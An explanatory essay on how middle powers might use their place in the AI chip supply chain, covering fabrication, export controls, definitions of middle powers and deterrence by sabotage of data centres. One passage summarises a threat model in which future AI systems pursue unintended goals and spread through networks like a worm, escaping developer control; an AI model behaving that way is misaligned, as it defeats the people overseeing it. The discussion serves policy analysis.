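# Middle powers in AI governance and their hold on the chip supply chain

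## How AI chips are made and where other states come in

In AI governance, a middle power is a state that ranks below the United States and China but can still affect what those two do, though writers define the group in different ways. The United States and China lead in frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, but neither makes the most advanced AI chips without firms from other states. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that AI developers use. A Taiwanese company manufactures most of them with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and the memory used alongside them comes mainly from South Korea. China has its own chip designers and factories. It is still constrained in several advanced parts of the industry, according to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a survey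 that draws on OECD reports and company filings.

Chips matter to governments because frontier AI depends on compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients, which anyone who obtains them can copy almost for free. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them and inspectors can count them, and a building with thousands of them uses so much power that it is hard to hide. Several steps in making chips each depend on a few firms, and newcomers cannot catch up quickly. The paper also acknowledges that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware and that some dangerous systems for narrow tasks need little compute. Controlling chips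 therefore mostly means controlling the largest general-purpose systems.

### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator (a processor specialised for the calculations that AI requires) begins as a design. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia chips make up most of the world's AI compute. AMD is Nvidia's main rival in selling accelerators to other companies, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei design chips for their own services. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand, so engineers design and test the circuits with electronic design automation software, most of which comes from three companies. Switching suppliers is slow because the software, the libraries of ready-made circuits and the factory's specifications all have to work together.

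Nvidia's chips are made in factories, known as fabs, that other companies own. A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. Workers coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Other machines then etch material away, deposit new material, and clean and inspect the result. The cycle repeats for each layer, and Marciniak, citing the OECD, reports that the whole process can take more than a thousand steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. American and Japanese firms lead in most other equipment. A fab needs the full set of machines, plus engineers and spare parts to keep them running. Without etching machines, for example, it can't make chips, however many lithography machines it has.

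Making some chips takes as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Japanese firms are strong suppliers, especially of wafers and photoresists. A photoresist costs far less than a lithography machine, but a fab that runs out cannot simply switch brands, because purity standards are extreme and testing a replacement takes a long time.

Fabrication is the stage where one firm has the largest lead. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took an estimated 75 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market tracker Counterpoint Research (Lahiri, *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, 2026). Contract chipmakers, or foundries, build chips to other companies' designs. For the previous quarter, Counterpoint put TSMC's share at 73 per cent, close to the 72.5 per cent estimated by a second tracker, TrendForce (Focus Taiwan,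 *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

These figures cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones for cars and household appliances, and they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processors. In the third quarter, 79 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue came from 7-nanometre technology and below, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). (The nanometre labels refer to generations of technology and no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.) TSMC also had about 90 per cent of contract production at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, according to Sastry and colleagues.

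China's three largest foundries together held about 8.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, down from 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). Their sales did not shrink, and sales at the largest, SMIC, rose 20 per cent in that quarter. But Chinese firms have added capacity mostly in older generations of chips, while customers' spending has gone to the newest ones.

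An accelerator also needs fast enough memory, or its processor spends much of its time idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) meets this need by stacking several memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. The only major makers are SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Their current market shares are less certain than those of the foundries. 김 (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*, a Korean business report from June, puts Micron's share in the mid-teens, which would leave the two Korean firms with about 85 per cent. Micron aims to pass 20 per cent by the end of the year. Nvidia's chief executive said in June that all three makers had qualified to supply HBM4, the newest generation.

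Market-share figures are more reliable for DRAM, the broader class of memory chips from which manufacturers build HBM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Samsung 38 per cent, SK hynix 29, Micron 21 and China's CXMT 9. If read as HBM shares, these figures overstate the American and Chinese positions and understate South Korea's position in AI.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit. The most important packaging method for AI accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Packaging used to be a simple finishing step, but it now helps determine how fast data moves and how much power the unit draws, and a fault at this stage can ruin several expensive chips at once. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the finished units on boards and assemble these into servers and racks.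 Cloud companies install the racks alongside switches, optical cables, power supplies and cooling, and a shortage of any of these can leave delivered chips unused.

By this last step, American companies again hold most of the hardware. At the end of 2025, five US companies owned 71 per cent of the AI compute tracked in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The dataset does not cover every chip, so the true share may differ somewhat.

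| Step | Leading firms and home states | Concentration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia: most of the world's AI compute | Epoch AI |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (owned by Siemens of Germany) | Three principal suppliers | Marciniak |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Only supplier of EUV machines | Sastry and colleagues |
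| Other tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Four leading suppliers, with partly different products | Marciniak |
| Wafers and chemicals | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (Japan) | Japanese firms prominent in wafers and photoresists | Marciniak |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 75%, about 6.4% and about 5% of contract chipmaking, third quarter of 2026 | Lahiri |
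| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Micron in the mid-teens, June 2026 | 김 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (US); Samsung (South Korea); JCET (China) | Several providers; CoWoS especially important for AI | Marciniak |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wiwynn, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | Several competing manufacturers | Marciniak |
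| Installation | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (US) | 71% of tracked AI compute, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

Competition at one step of the supply chain does little to reduce dependence if all the competitors rely on the same supplier at another step. A cloud company that designs its own accelerator needs Nvidia less, but it needs TSMC as much as before if TSMC makes both its chips and Nvidia's.

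The companies in the table do not always do their work in their home states. TSMC already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona and has committed $265 billion to plants in the United States. Micron is counting on a new plant in Taiwan and a packaging site in Singapore to expand its output. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) uses a framework that divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, and records which ones involve a country's own firms and which take place on its territory, for 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies take part in nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms take part in one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control. The government also needs legal authority over the goods or the firm.

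### Export controls and harsher measures

Governments usually exercise that authority through export controls, which legally require a firm to obtain a government licence before it sells a listed item abroad. ASML needs permission from the Dutch government to export its advanced machines, and American chip firms need it from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce. A government can grant a licence, refuse it or attach terms. Early in 2026 the US government licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under conditions, according to *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Brackett judges that US controls have slowed China's AI industry but have not crippled it, partly because of smuggling and partly because Chinese firms have developed substitutes.

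A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends licensing to chips that stay abroad while a customer uses them over the internet. Earlier controls dealt mainly with shipments of chips and servers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that offers Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US regulatory measure of chip capacity. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and certain other states. If a foreign data centre starts to offer that much access after the chips are delivered, its operator needs American permission to use chips that it already owns.

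According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires foundries and packaging firms worldwide to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless the chip's designer has approved or authorised status. Designers headquartered in Israel, for example, cannot obtain authorised status and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The US government therefore has a say over which customers a Taiwanese foundry may serve, and a middle power with a foundry on its soil may share the licensing power with Washington. The US claims this kind of authority over foreign-made goods partly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers items that depend on American technology.

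Licensing is only part of what a state can do about another state's AI infrastructure. From mild to severe, the main options are these:

- A government can put conditions on sales, for instance by requiring a data centre to check and record who its customers are.
- It can refuse licences, which stops new deliveries but leaves the buyer with everything already installed.
- It can order its firms to withdraw servicing, so that machines already in the buyer's factory go without engineers, spare parts and adjustment.
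- It can impose sanctions, which bar its firms and banks from dealing with a named company or with that company's customers.
- It can turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or agents to damage a data centre or a training run while it denies responsibility.
- It can launch an armed attack on data centres, chip plants or the power stations that supply them.

The measures in the middle of this list are available only to states that have something to withhold. For example, a state can withdraw servicing for the machines only if its firms provide it. Sabotage and armed attack do not require a place in the supply chain, but they carry a much greater risk of retaliation.

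### Why anyone proposes this

Some people who want governments to intervene fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field, and especially an ASI that escapes its developers' control. Sastry and colleagues, who write about advanced models in general, give part of the reasoning. Future models may pursue goals that nobody intended and may spread through computer networks as a worm does. This could happen inside the developer's own company before any product goes on sale, and rules on how customers use AI would then come too late. They therefore want governments to oversee development as well, and they treat compute as the most practical place to start.

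Another fear is that ASI will work exactly as its owner wishes. The first state or company to build it might gain a military and economic lead that nobody else could contest, and a government can worry about this even if it is fully confident in the engineers. Other governments have the more ordinary aim of securing access to frontier AI on acceptable terms. Marciniak observes that dependence on foreign providers can narrow a government's choices even without an explicit threat.

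These motives lead to different policies. A government that fears loss of control has reason to slow every developer, including its allies. For a government that fears domination, delaying the leader may be enough, and helping a second developer catch up might work just as well. A government that mainly wants access has to maintain the chip supply, because it hopes to trade its supplies for a share of the AI that the chips make possible.

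## What "middle power" means, and which states count

The term "middle power" is much older than AI, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on what it means. They have used three main tests: how a state ranks in material power, how it conducts diplomacy, and whether it has unusual influence in a single field.

### The older tests

The oldest approach is to rank states. In the late sixteenth century, the Italian political thinker Giovanni Botero divided states into great, middle and small, and defined a middle state as one strong enough to stand without outside help. Modern versions compare economic output and other material measures. In 2001, academics at the universities of Leicester and Nottingham described this as the traditional and most common method. Its weakness is that the numbers have no obvious cutoff. Since the end of the Cold War, academics and other experts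 have called 53 countries middle powers. They have also called eight countries both middle and great powers: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

The political scientist Laura Neack identifies middle powers by their conduct instead. In her account, these states look for multilateral solutions, accept compromises, mediate in other states' disputes and build coalitions that keep international institutions working. Canada, with its long record of peacekeeping, is the usual example. But a state could fail this test by changing its foreign policy, even if its economy, army and industries stayed the same. The test also fits chip supplies badly, because a state that cut off a superpower's chips would not be acting as a mediator and might no longer count as a middle power, even though its power would be most visible then.

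Soeya Yoshihide, a Japanese scholar, ties middle-power diplomacy to the issues in which a state invests its resources and knowledge, such as human rights, the environment or arms control. Under this functional test, a state's standing varies by issue, so the test can take account of both the Netherlands' modest army and its position as home to ASML. But it can also count almost any state as a middle power, because most states matter to others in some field and nobody has fixed how much influence is enough. Soeya also expects middle powers to avoid direct confrontation with great powers.

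Scholars have not settled on one of these tests, probably mainly because the tests serve different purposes. Ranking states helps to guess who would win a conflict, while studying their conduct helps explain why international institutions survive. States that meet the same test can still have little in common. Eduard Jordaan of Singapore Management University separates "traditional" middle powers, which are wealthy and stable but have little influence in their own regions, from "emerging" ones, which are more unequal and regionally powerful.

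Governments also have reasons to call themselves middle powers. Louis St. Laurent, a Canadian prime minister, called his country "a power of the middle rank" and made a similar case for its independence when he sought a seat on the UN Security Council. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes such diplomatic self-description among the criteria used to identify middle powers, along with material capability, regional influence and conduct in multilateral institutions.

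### Definitions made for AI

Most AI-specific definitions of "middle power" exclude states that build frontier AI. They differ on what a state must have to qualify, and these requirements usually depend on what the author wants middle powers to do.

Schwab and colleagues, who want to compare regulations, define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that "currently hosts no frontier developer", but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it leverage over how companies deploy AI models and what developers have to demonstrate. A jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations by 30 July 2026. They take that threshold from a Californian law and rely on outside estimates of each model's training compute. France and Canada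 come closest to hosting a frontier developer, because Mistral AI and Cohere both train general-purpose models, but with less compute than the threshold.

A clear threshold makes the study easy to repeat, but it also means that France would stop being a middle power if Mistral trained one larger model, even if France had gained very little influence. The positive half of the definition is much looser. Kenya and Nigeria qualify partly because they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and a definition limited to advanced economies would have left them out. Yet Schwab and colleagues find that only 22 per cent of the provisions they collected are in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. So the definition covers places that could regulate AI, whether or not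 they have done much of it.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers have lost the race to build frontier AI but could still lead in adopting it in their governments and economies. In its summary of the paper, the Foundation for American Innovation defines middle powers as "nations with significant institutional and industrial capacity but without frontier AI development capability". This definition excludes the poorest countries, because a state needs working companies and a working bureaucracy before AI can transform them. A chip industry is neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify, although in the summary the foundation encourages each state to look for an economic bottleneck that it could occupy.

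In a footnote to *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht describes AI middle powers as advanced economies with no strong independent standing in AI, and suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a rough proxy, with the United Kingdom first among equals. The proxy works badly for supply chains because the G20, a forum of large economies, includes Argentina but not Taiwan. The Netherlands is represented only through the European Union's seat, although the essay mentions controls on ASML's machines as one of the few ways a middle power might slow AI down.

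Chatham House, a London think tank, is interested in sovereignty, which it defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interest. Its paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses "middle powers" to mean "countries that cannot compete with the US and China in the AI race" but still want to influence how others develop, deploy and govern the technology. The second part of this definition is an ambition, which any country can declare. Saudi Arabia, for example, has announced that it aims to become an AI superpower by 2030. In practice, Chatham House narrows the field by choosing countries that have a national plan related to AI, differ in their levels of investment and innovation, and have prospects for regional cooperation. Its interviews covered Thailand and Vietnam as well as France and the United Kingdom.

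Two other accounts list states instead of defining the term. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from Brookings, another Washington think tank, names "Europe, Japan, South Korea, and others". The list favours states with strong manufacturing because the paper's proposal is about AI in factories, power grids and hospitals. The paper recommends that these states pool factory data, public purchasing and computing so that dependence on foreign AI doesn't become subordination, and advises them against using their positions in the chip industry to exert pressure. One of its examples shows why these governments worry about access. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

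Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* proposes a more combative plan. Davidson writes for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The middle powers he has in mind are "liberal democracies with influence over AI" such as the United Kingdom, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and fears that the United States could then dominate everyone else. Until then, the United States needs help to stay ahead of China, and he wants middle powers to exchange that help for lasting access to frontier AI. His choice of middle powers makes sense because the plan requires them to have something to offer, and several of them supply things that American AI companies need.

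Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, brings back part of the older test of conduct by looking at mediation between the superpowers. Tran's "technological swing states" are "middle powers with both technological capacity and strategic flexibility". They have substantial technical and political resources but cannot impose rules on the whole system. A state need not have every kind of resource, which may include research and skilled workers, a place in a critical supply chain, infrastructure such as data centres and submarine cables, or influence in the bodies that set standards.

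Flexibility matters in Tran's account because neither superpower can fully check what the other's AI systems do. A state that deals with both can offer audits, certification or common standards, and can delay choosing a side. Tran studies three states that do this in different ways. South Korea delays and hedges because its chipmakers depend on both American technology and Chinese customers. Singapore cooperates with each side on selected subjects. India tries to change what the negotiations are about, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to move the discussion towards development and inclusion.

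The political analyst Cliff Kupchan had already used "swing states" for six leading middle powers: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Only India is also on Tran's list. Kupchan chose states with large economies and active diplomacy that do not align closely with a great power, whereas Tran chose states with technology and included South Korea, an American ally. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* puts more weight on flexibility, describing middle powers as advanced economies that are "currently leaving their options for AI strategy open". Read literally, that would mean a country stops being a middle power once it commits to one superpower.

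Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, who want to prevent ASI, give the bleakest account. Their *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (AI Scenarios, 2025) describes middle powers as states that lack the strength to compete in an AI race and cannot deter AI development "through unilateral pressure". The authors have since proposed a treaty under which these states would act together.

This definition risks making the argument circular. If a middle power is by definition unable to deter a superpower alone, it follows without any evidence that it must join a coalition. The paper partly avoids the problem by discussing possible exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would build domestic supply chains "in a handful of years". Some middle powers have nuclear arsenals, which the paper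 treats as a very shaky means of deterrence in this case. Both are empirical claims that could turn out to be wrong, and a state that proved an exception would presumably no longer count as a middle power.

Their purpose also affects how they treat alliances. AI Scenarios calls siding with one superpower the "Vassal's Wager", because the smaller state is betting that its patron will build artificial superintelligence (ASI) first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and afterwards respect its ally's sovereignty. For Chatham House, alignment can be a rational choice that brings speed and stability, provided that the smaller state negotiates the terms and keeps some way out. The disagreement is largely about how powerful AI will become, since a smaller state can renegotiate with an ally that is merely richer but may have nothing to offer one that has ASI.

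### Carney's speech at Davos

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, brought the term "middle power" to a much larger audience in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), says he urged middle powers to work together so that hegemons could not crush them by coercion. It calls the speech viral and paraphrases its best-known line, a warning that middle powers with no place at the table would be on the menu.

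Carney's usage was closer to St. Laurent's than to Schwab's. He was describing his own country and inviting others to join it, so a government could become a middle power in his sense largely by accepting. Within weeks, ECFR applied the idea to AI, proposing a club of the European Union and "like-minded economies such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea" that would share the costs of research and computing. Like-mindedness is a sensible requirement for a club, whose members have to trust each other, but it would be a poor guide to which states could disrupt anything.

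It is hard to say how much the speech changed the research. The paper by Amadori and his co-authors had appeared the month before. Leicht and Ball's paper and the Chatham House report came out in mid-February, and Chatham House had been gathering material since at least February 2025. In July, Liu noted a growing focus on "so-called middle powers" in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), but did not settle how much of it was due to Carney. Carney probably popularised a term AI researchers were already using and turned more of the conversation towards joint action.

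### Six hard cases

The differences between these definitions matter most for places that do not fit the usual picture of a medium-sized state. In the table, "yes" means that the author names the place as a middle power or the wording clearly covers it. "Unclear" means that the wording can be read either way or the author gives an open-ended list.

| Definition | Taiwan | European Union | Russia | India | United Kingdom | United Arab Emirates |
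|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab and colleagues: no frontier developer, but purchase over deployment | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leicht and Ball: institutional and industrial capacity without frontier AI | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leicht: G20 without the US and China | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatham House: cannot compete, but wants influence over AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
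| Brookings: Europe, Japan, South Korea and others | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Davidson: liberal democracies with influence over AI | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Tran: technological capacity and strategic flexibility | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Scenarios: cannot compete or deter alone | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

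Taiwan does badly on the older tests. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and without a seat at the United Nations it has few chances to mediate or build coalitions there. Its influence comes from TSMC instead. Schwab and colleagues avoid the question of recognition by studying legal orders, and include Taiwan because it makes and enforces its own rules on AI. Taiwan has a harder time meeting Tran's criterion of flexibility. It has plenty of technology, but China claims the island, so a threat to side with Beijing would not be very believable.

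The European Union is hard to classify as a middle power because it isn't a state, though it has a large market, a seat in the G20, and, in its AI Act, the most developed attempt to regulate general-purpose models. Chatham House treats it as the leading example of shared sovereignty but doubts that it will ever lead in frontier AI. Tran treats it as a third regulatory model beside the American and Chinese ones, and concentrates on sovereign states. The distinction matters for chips because "the EU" can suggest a single supplier, although the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports.

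Whether Russia is a middle power depends almost entirely on whether military power counts. Most traditional lists rank it as a great power because of its nuclear arsenal and its permanent seat on the Security Council, but it is much weaker in AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, which leaves roughly 5 per cent for all other countries combined, including Russia. Schwab and colleagues include neither Russia nor the Netherlands in their sample, but they chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and for the languages their team could read, so the omissions do not imply that either country falls outside the category.

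Nearly every list of middle powers includes India, because it has a huge market, many software engineers and good relations with governments that distrust one another. Tran says that India does not dominate in advanced chips or frontier models and that its influence does not come from a chokepoint. India might persuade a superpower to accept a different standard, but it could not block that superpower's next data centre by withholding exports. The Middle Powers Initiative, a disarmament campaign, would exclude India because it reserves the term "middle power" for states that have renounced the nuclear arms race.

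The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is in London but belongs to an American company, which bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss. Schwab and colleagues count the country as having no frontier developer, which is reasonable if a laboratory is assigned to the country where its parent company has its headquarters. But the British government still has legal authority over DeepMind's people and offices on its territory, so Britain doesn't quite fit the usual picture of a middle power governing models built entirely elsewhere. Despite Britain's close ties to Washington, the United States used its technological dominance to demand concessions from it on trade and regulation, according to ECFR.

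The United Arab Emirates makes no AI chips but has become important by hosting them. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American-led project to build very large data centres, and gained access to advanced models in return for money and energy. Under President Biden, the US government had sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on the chips they could import. The Trump administration scrapped that system, and Leicht says the immediate reason was an export deal with the Emirates that the tiers would have blocked. He called the Emirati negotiations the only serious piece of AI geopolitics that a middle power had yet managed, at least in public view, although his G20 shortcut would not count the Emirates as a middle power.

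Hosting data centres gives the Emirates a limited hold. The centres and their power supply are on its territory, so it could in principle switch them off. But American licensing covers both new shipments of chips and some remote use of those already installed. Leicht reports that the US commerce secretary has suggested that exports might be easier to approve if American firms ran the data centres, which would also give those firms control of daily operations. Chatham House calls the Emirates a valued partner and rejects the word "vassal", but accepts that it depends on American technology. Other countries with cheap energy and money to invest could also offer sites, so the Emirates would be easier to replace than ASML or TSMC.

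### The working definition

Chatham House sensibly combines the older tests with the newer ones. It argues that economic size, military strength and diplomatic reach still matter, but that a distinctive capability such as chipmaking or cheap energy can raise a state above the rank those measures would give it. For supply chains, this means looking first at what a state does in the chain and then at its rank, because a state with an important factory may still be too exposed to retaliation to use it as leverage.

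From here on, a middle power is a state less powerful than the two superpowers, the United States and China, that can still affect what they do. "State" includes any government that controls a territory and enforces its own laws there, so Taiwan counts despite its limited recognition. The European Union counts as a body through which middle powers can act, and its members count separately. A middle power does not have to be a democracy or want to influence AI. If willingness were required, the definition would already settle whether middle powers are willing to act.

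The definition covers all five states in the table, but for different reasons. Taiwan can affect the superpowers through the chips it makes and the Emirates through the data centers it hosts, while India's influence is mainly diplomatic. Britain has research laboratories and nuclear weapons, and Russia has nuclear weapons but very little compute. A state can meet the definition without having leverage over a superpower, since it may do serious harm to another government without changing its decision. Some writers would exclude every state without nuclear weapons, on the grounds that a superpower could force it to back down.

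## Whether a state needs nuclear weapons to act against a superpower

The case for leaving out states without nuclear weapons depends on what a superpower might do to a smaller state that gets in its way. The version below is a reconstruction. Writers on AI and deterrence supply its parts, but they mostly use them to predict how the United States and China will treat each other. It has three premises:

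1. A superpower that expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to decide who dominates the world will punish any state that obstructs it, by force if necessary.
2. Only a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, limits how far that punishment can go.
3. Nobody believes a threat if the state making it could not survive the reply.

If all three hold, a state without nuclear weapons cannot credibly threaten a superpower's AI programme, however important its factories are.

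### Refused licences and armed sabotage

The argument is most convincing when a superpower could lose everything. In the race that AI Scenarios describes, a superpower about to lose for good may attack the nuclear-armed state in the lead. A government willing to run that risk would probably not tolerate obstruction from a small supplier. Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* cites Mark S. Bell's argument that nuclear weapons embolden states to act independently of their allies as well as deterring their enemies. Park applies this to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in which Moscow relied on its nuclear arsenal to keep Western forces out of the war.

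A superpower will only fight over ASI if its leaders take ASI seriously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Their subject is war between the United States and China, but the same doubt would affect how either country treats a supplier. Leaders who don't expect ASI would see a loss of chips as a serious trade dispute. Rendall et al. add that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and that a superpower might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A middle power would therefore face less danger of a violent response if it acted early, but it would also have the least evidence then to justify acting.

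Force may not get the superpower what it wants, either. Bombing a chip factory would not give it chips, and an occupying army would still need the factory's engineers and foreign suppliers to cooperate. Force makes more sense against a state that is destroying data centres, because it might stop further attacks.

The premise about second-strike capability overstates what nuclear weapons can deter. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, so nobody would have believed an American threat to start a nuclear war over it. Similarly, France could not credibly threaten nuclear war over tariffs or losing access to American AI models. Most of the punishment a chip supplier could expect is of this kind, and nuclear weapons offer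 little protection against it.

Other things can limit punishment, including the harm it would do to the superpower. In October 1973 Arab oil producers, none of which had nuclear weapons, stopped selling oil to the United States because it was arming Israel. American officials discussed seizing oilfields but never did so, and most of the producers lifted the embargo the following March. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody thought that oil would settle who ruled the world, but these states withheld something vital from a superpower without being invaded.

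Whether a threat is credible depends on what the smaller state threatens to do. If it threatens to bomb a superpower's data centres, the superpower can reasonably doubt that the smaller state would invite its own destruction. If it refuses an export licence, it has already acted, and the superpower has to decide whether to start a war to restore supply. The refusal kills nobody, and the government can reverse it. It might still fail, for example because the buyer has large stocks or can retaliate economically, but the supplier does not need nuclear weapons to try. The exclusion argument therefore applies much better to armed sabotage than to export controls.

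### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In one of the best-known proposals about AI and deterrence, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that powerful states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects involved. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

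*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. A state that tried could expect rivals to derail its project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, armed attack, all backed by the possibility of further military escalation. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing, and they would all avoid the dangers of a race.

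One objection is that governments may not know when to act. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the Soviet Union's first nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive samples from the air. AI research leaves no such trace. Sputnik surprised Washington in 1957, and the cheap and capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised it again more recently. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

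Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if companies learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat, a situation they regard as dangerously unstable. They also note that some advances in AI do not need large clusters of chips in known places, so attacks on data centres would not prevent them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although they allow for an exception if one side seems about to gain a decisive advantage.

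Middle powers have a further problem with MAIM. They could try covert sabotage and deny responsibility, which would reduce the risk of punishment. But a superpower that does not know who attacked it, or why, has no reason to change its policy to satisfy them. Deniable sabotage can therefore delay a superpower without deterring it, because deterrence requires the superpower to know who is making the threat and what would end it.

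A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long attacks on compute would delay a country's AI development. It starts with forecasts of how much compute the United States and China will have and how quickly better algorithms will let developers do more with the same chips. It then removes part of one country's compute and calculates how much later that country could train an AI system of a given capability. The scenarios vary in the scale and duration of the attacks and in how the victim uses its remaining chips.

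The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. For attacks in the final year before ASI, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. The victim recovers quickly because it installs more new chips each year and its researchers retain what they have already learned.

Pooling the surviving compute shortens the delay further. In one version of the model, the victim's government takes nine-tenths of the remaining compute, and of everything built later, and gives it to the country's leading developer, which uses all of it for AI research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium-sized attack. After some smaller attacks, the leading developer ends up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

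These figures depend on uncertain forecasts, especially of how much AI will speed up AI research. The model also assumes that the victim keeps building on schedule, so the real delay could be longer if private investors refused to pay for data centres under attack. The modeller concludes that armed attacks on compute could not hold back a determined superpower indefinitely, but leaves open whether cyberattacks or economic pressure could deter one. An armed attack looks especially unwise for a middle power, which would risk national destruction to delay a superpower by a few years. A supply cut-off would also only delay the superpower, but with much less risk of war.

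### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

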